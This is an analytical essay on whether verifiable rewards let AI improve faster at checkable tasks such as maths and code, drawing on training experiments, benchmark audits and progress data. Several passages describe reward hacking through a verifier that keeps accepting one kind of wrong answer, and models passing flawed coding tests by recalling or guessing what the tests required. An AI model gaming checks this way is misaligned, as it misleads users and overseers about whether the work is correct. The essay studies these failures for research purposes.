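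In a visual reasoning experiment, by contrast, rewards from a program improved the model more than rewards from a model judge. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 5B video generator to solve puzzles such as mazes by drawing the solution. A program scored each video in one run and a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged it in the other, with everything else the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generator's score rose from 0.470 to 0.548 with the program's rewards, 0.508 with the judge's and 0.503 with more supervised training.

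Some of the program's advantage may exist because the test used the same kind of scoring program as the training. The better comparison uses 50 kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data, each with its own scoring program. On these, the model scored 0.377 after training with the program and 0.345 after training with the judge.

The judge was a poor substitute because it was inaccurate. Model judges missed wrong colours and changed shapes, and when Xu and colleagues ran six of them twice on the same videos, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed. The two experiments suggest that the accuracy of the reward matters more than whether a program produces it. That fits Wei's "low noise" property, but it also means an accurate enough reward model can train a model on tasks that have no verifier.

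How the model explored mattered as much as the reward. When Xu and colleagues kept the scoring program but varied the model's attempts with another method, the score was only 0.504. That method often damaged the images before it produced a different solution.

### Wrong verdicts and partial credit

If a verifier accepts wrong answers (false positives) with probability a and rejects correct ones (false negatives) with probability b, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one receives a. The difference is 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 10%, correct answers still receive 0.8 more on average. Random errors weaken the signal, but they don't reverse it unless a and b add up to more than 1.

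On hard problems, false positives can do more harm than false negatives. Suppose a model is right in 10 out of 1,000 attempts. If the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of the 990 wrong answers, about 20 of them are rewarded, twice the number of correct answers. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, it will usually reject none of the 10. Under GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets as much weight as a single correct answer would.

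Random false positives favour no particular wrong answer. A verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, because each reward makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer again, which is how reward hacking develops.

A small amount of verifier error need not prevent learning. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. One of the researchers reviewed 101 acceptances and 76 rejections and disagreed with two of each. Training with these programs raised the share of statements the model could refute in one attempt from 30% to 50%, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking. They did not vary the error rate, so their result doesn't show how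 much error would prevent learning.

The experiments tested Wei's fifth property, continuous reward. One version of the model earned a reward only if its example contradicted the statement's conclusion. The other also earned partial credit for satisfying the statement's conditions and for correct formatting. Wei's law predicts that partial credit will help, but the averages over four training runs of each version were close, at 49% with partial credit and 46% without it.

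A larger difference appeared when Zouak and colleagues showed the models true theorems, which have no counterexamples. The version without partial credit recognised 65% of them as true, against 34% for the version with it. Zouak and colleagues attribute this to the partial credit, which a model could earn for examples that refuted nothing. But the version with partial credit also lost 0.3 points whenever it answered that it had no counterexample, which may have discouraged that answer. Either way, a more detailed reward can train behaviour its designers did not intend.

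### What carries over to other problems

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that skills learned through RLVR can carry over to new problems, at least of the same kind. They compress the changes that training makes to a model, because a change that can be described very briefly can store few memorised answers. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy they can guarantee on new problems is 9% to 51% above the base model's.

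Evidence that skills carry over to other subjects needs more caution, because a model can score higher just by writing its answers differently. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after RLVR on 500 multiple-choice science questions. The original model often wrote "The correct answer is B", while the trained one put B in a box. With a grading program that counted only boxed answers, the gain was 30.6 points. When Lyu graded the same responses with a program that accepted both forms, the gain was 9.8 points.

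Across four pairs of 7B models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the boxed-answer format. The share was about 2% for a 32B pair, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked. The format made almost no difference on mathematics tests, where both models in a pair nearly always used boxes. The artefact therefore casts doubt on claims about transfer much more than on the gains in mathematics.

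Researchers can also turn a subject without a verifier into checkable questions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, took texts on farming, law and medicine, hid one term in a set of linked facts, and trained models to fill in the blank. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.1% to 69.2% in agriculture, from 54.1% to 57.0% in law and from 67.2% to 69.1% in medicine. Many of the test questions had definite answers, so these gains are weak evidence that the training would help a model advise a client or treat a patient.

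### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Wei explains the law by the amount of signal in each training step. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A model that learns to predict text gets about 3 bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which can run to 10,000 tokens on a mathematics problem and over a million on a long software task. The reward averages a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and it averages 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time.

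By this reasoning, a long task is hard to learn from even if checking the result takes a second. Ord therefore expects reinforcement learning to bring deep but narrow gains. Wei's properties include the time needed to check a solution but not the time needed to produce one.

Later experiments support the first half of this argument better than the second. Zhu and colleagues compressed the changes from training by a factor of about 15,000 and kept 84% to 97% of the performance, so the model did not need to store much new information. But the gains were not always narrow. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics raised the HumanEval programming score by 24.4 points, although almost none of the prompts involved programming. A small amount of new information may produce large gains if the base model already has most of the skill.

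Ord also argues that most of the gain in reasoning models comes from being able to use longer chains of reasoning, with a smaller gain at any fixed length. From OpenAI's charts, he estimates that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much computing power when the model answers, or 10,000 times as much during reinforcement learning.

Training can help without extra computation when the model answers. Xu and colleagues' video model improved even though it used 30 steps to produce a solution both before and after training. Yin and colleagues' models also improved on AIME after training with attempts of at most 3,072 tokens, though their answers may have grown longer within that limit. Neither experiment measures how much of a frontier model's gains come from extra computation, so Ord may still be right that most of them do.

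### The limits of small models

If a 4B model can improve at mathematics without a verifier, then a verifier is not always necessary. It is harder to estimate from small models how much a verifier adds at the frontier, because several results changed with size even among the small models. The base model overtook the trained one at 1.5B but not at 7B, and formatting accounted for most of the reported gain on other subjects at 7B but almost none of it at 32B. The 32B model also had a different training recipe, so size may not be the only reason for that second difference.

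Yin and colleagues' 4B runs were also shorter, each taking about three hours and 60 rounds of attempts, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. Sixty rounds give a model little time to find a reward model's weaknesses, so short runs could easily miss the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw in large-scale training.

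## Whether checkable work has improved faster than other work

If Wei is right, AI should have improved faster on checkable tasks than on hard-to-check ones. Settling this takes measurements of leading models over several years, which small training runs can't provide. Most of the good measurements cover only checkable work.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses:

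- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks
- the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code and a computer scores how accurate the resulting program is

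Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. A single straight line did worse, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the exact rate is uncertain.

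A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, with no sign of acceleration. The law would not predict this, because a computer can score WeirdML as easily as other programming tasks. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. If so, for progress to speed up, a task must be checkable and also resemble what developers train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

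The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks which are harder to verify "may not have seen the same speedup". It had no measure of such tasks, so its study shows that checkable work sped up but not that other work fell behind. The study also doesn't show that the verifier caused the whole speedup, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within the same few months.

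### Open problems in mathematics

Progress in mathematics then became much faster. Damon Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians using them resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. They resolved almost a third of the top 300 in the same six months, compared with a usual rate of about 1% a year.

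One of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's Claude models in November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the formal proof on the day of the announcement, as 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can check the proof, though it is too long for anyone to read.

These results compare AI with people, not mathematics with a hard-to-check subject. But some mathematical results are easier to check than others. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all whole numbers and may take only seconds to check. A long proof takes experts months to review unless somebody writes it in Lean. If ease of checking drove AI's success, counterexamples should make up a larger share of AI's results than of people's.

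Binder found that explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of those that people produced over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up about a third of both. Less than three weeks earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's progress was skewed towards easily checked parts of mathematics, "like finding counterexamples". Binder's count does not support that example, but it is only weak evidence against Wei's law, because Lean makes long proofs checkable too. Binder roughly estimates that translating a solution into Lean costs $940 in computing on average, so for an AI company a long proof may be almost as easy to check as a counterexample.

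Patel's broader contrast was between solving problems and inventing theories. Binder's list can't test it because the list contains only problems that people had already posed. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August 2026, Ord argued that choosing the question is often half the work or more. Even a machine that could prove each statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through every statement that fits on one line of a journal, because there are too many.

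Ord sees very little evidence that AI can pose good questions, and points out that developers have no good benchmark, training data or verifiable reward for this skill. Wei's law predicts this weakness. But Ord accepts that, without a benchmark, there is also little evidence that the weakness exists. Patel replies that AI solved one of mathematics' most famous problems without this ability. That is a good reason not to dismiss what AI has done, but it does not show whether AI is improving more slowly at posing questions than at answering them.

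### Passing tests and getting merged

Programming allows a closer comparison because tests and people can grade the same work. A patch may pass the tests even though the project's maintainers would refuse to add it to their code.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by that figure. After this correction, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected patches were just badly written, but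 others did not fix the bug or broke other code.

That is a difference in level, but Wei's law also concerns how fast performance improves. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR fairly calls this weak evidence of slower progress. It also notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review.

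The tests also have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a specific function name that the bug report did not mention, and others checked for fixes to bugs other than the one reported. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also recall details of some problems or their human-written fixes, so the models had seen them in training.

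About 82 of the benchmark's problems (16%) are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026, so it must have passed most of the flawed problems, perhaps by remembering or guessing what the tests required.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken because their tests reject correct work or accept incomplete work. The fastest-rising scores for checkable work are therefore partly unreliable.

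The coding company Cognition has tried to measure whether maintainers would want the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for correctness, tests, style and scope. A patch earns a weighted score, or zero if it fails a criterion that would stop a merge. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and stricter criteria. On this version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, against 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

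Reinforcement learning seems able to raise this kind of score too. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further training of an open model, Kimi K3, which raised its score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0% and on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, from 68.5% to 73.0%. But on FrontierCode 2.0 the trained model scored only 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the older version. Some of SWE-2's gain may have been specific to the older benchmark, which Cognition had built. FrontierCode also makes the comparison between checkable and other work less clear, because the maintainers wrote down what they would accept, which made a matter of judgement much easier to check.

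### Computer use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked in June 2026 why AI had improved so much more slowly at using computers than at mathematics and code, even though computer tasks such as ordering a product online or filing a tax return are also easy to check.

Patel's main answer is that computer use is hard to practise repeatedly, or lacks what Patel calls "grindability". A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding task, each in an identical copy of the software, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel also notes that models see much less good training data with images than with text, and that an hour of video takes up about as much room as a million tokens. Any of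 these could have slowed progress, so computer use doesn't isolate the effect of repeatable practice.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed similar conditions in November 2025, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Practice has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so a program can score each one. Only the last condition is about verification. Wei's "scalable" property covers checking many solutions at once but not producing them.

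Scores on computer use are now high. In the same month that Patel called progress slow, R&D World reported a score of 85.0% for Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. The benchmark versions differ, so the gap between the scores does not measure progress. Developers can reset and repeat offline tasks, so the high scores are compatible with Patel's explanation, but they are weaker evidence about performance on live websites. In August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treated fast, reliable computer use as something to come.

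If progress was as slow as Patel thinks, ease of training was not proportional to verifiability here, though Wei's prediction that AI will eventually solve such tasks could still be right. If the law also required that models be able to practice a task repeatedly, it would explain a slow start followed by quick gains once developers had built good imitations for models to practice on.

The extra condition makes the law harder to test on the work people most want to know about. Patel's other examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. All three take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can replay the attempt. If AI improves slowly at such work, either the delay or the inability to replay attempts could be the cause.

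### Work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI can also improve quickly without a program to grade the results. It uses real projects from freelancing sites, and people compare what the AI delivers with a professional's work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

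Whether this is slower than progress on checkable work depends on the scale. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 7.1 percentage points a month over eight months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index by 3.0 points a month over thirteen. But a two-point gain doubles the number of successes when the score starts at 2%, and adds only 4% when it starts at 50%. Measured as odds (successes divided by failures), the best score rose by about 38% a month on SWE-Bench Pro and about 29% on the Remote Labor Index, a much smaller gap. These figures are rough, because the periods differ and many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

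Comparing two releases gives no clearer ranking. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose by 23.4 points on the Remote Labor Index, 13.6 on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, and only 4.6 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work graded against a list of criteria.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, states that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including those that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. In Anthropic's own programming work, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

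Claude graded those sessions, counting one as a success if it judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. A model judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of tasks changes over time. Open-ended tasks also aren't necessarily hard to check. In Anthropic's example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude had to decide how to look for the cause, but once it had found the faulty setting, it could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix worked.

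Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to measuring judgement. The company asked various models what they would do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude, which was shown how each session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, if Claude judged both models equally fairly.

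Ord is much less convinced that such abilities are keeping up, at least in mathematics. He and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic's claim covers only what it can measure, while Ord is writing about something that nobody measures well. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Ord is more persuasive about the unmeasured abilities, because a trend in the squishy abilities that Anthropic can measure is weak evidence about the ones it can't.

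### Other explanations for the gains

Even if mathematics and code did improve faster, verification might not be the main reason. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists others: coding is profitable, AI companies employ many people who are good at it, and thinking step by step often helps with both subjects. Toner still considers automatic grading the main reason, because it lets developers train for as long as they have computing power instead of paying people to mark every attempt.

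Commercial priority explains the gains in code better than those in mathematics, which few customers pay for. Binder regards skill at mathematics as largely a side effect of spending on coding and other valuable work. If so, commercial priority improved mathematics only indirectly, through skills that carried over. But famous proofs bring publicity, so companies have also had some reason to pursue mathematics directly.

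Mathematics and code also have a lot of training text, including worked solutions, while Patel thinks a shortage of suitable data held back computer use. If developers collect data separately for each subject, subjects with plenty of data could improve faster whether or not their answers are easy to check. Epoch AI considers this one possible reason scores on different benchmarks rise together, along with some general underlying ability. It also considers how well gains from reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that are harder to verify an open question.

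Using more computing power per answer raises scores without further training. It may also favour checkable work, because a model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. But not all the open problems needed enormous budgets. For nine solved problems with usable data, Binder estimates that the successful attempt cost about $110 on average, though this figure is very uncertain. The solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was an outlier at about $2.7 million.

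Better base models are another possible explanation. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a separate analysis of those figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining needs no answer key or tests, and a better base model gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. Faster progress in pretraining could explain part of the 2026 leap in mathematics, but it can't explain the acceleration Epoch AI found, which began with the reasoning models of 2024.

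Tasks may also come to look checkable because models have improved at them. In August 2026, a researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate what an image shows. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded simply as right or wrong, and most from GPT-5 onward succeeded, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been rising since GPT-3.5.

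The earliest attempts were so poor that a verifier could hardly have distinguished between them, so the task would have seemed unsuitable for RLVR. The same 14 requirements became a useful test once models could meet some of them. This was only one programming task, with three attempts per model, and tasks such as judging a research idea may stay hard to check however good the attempts become. But if tasks often become easier to check as models improve, people will call some tasks uncheckable partly because AI is still bad at them, and a list of checkable tasks will contain many that AI has already begun to master.
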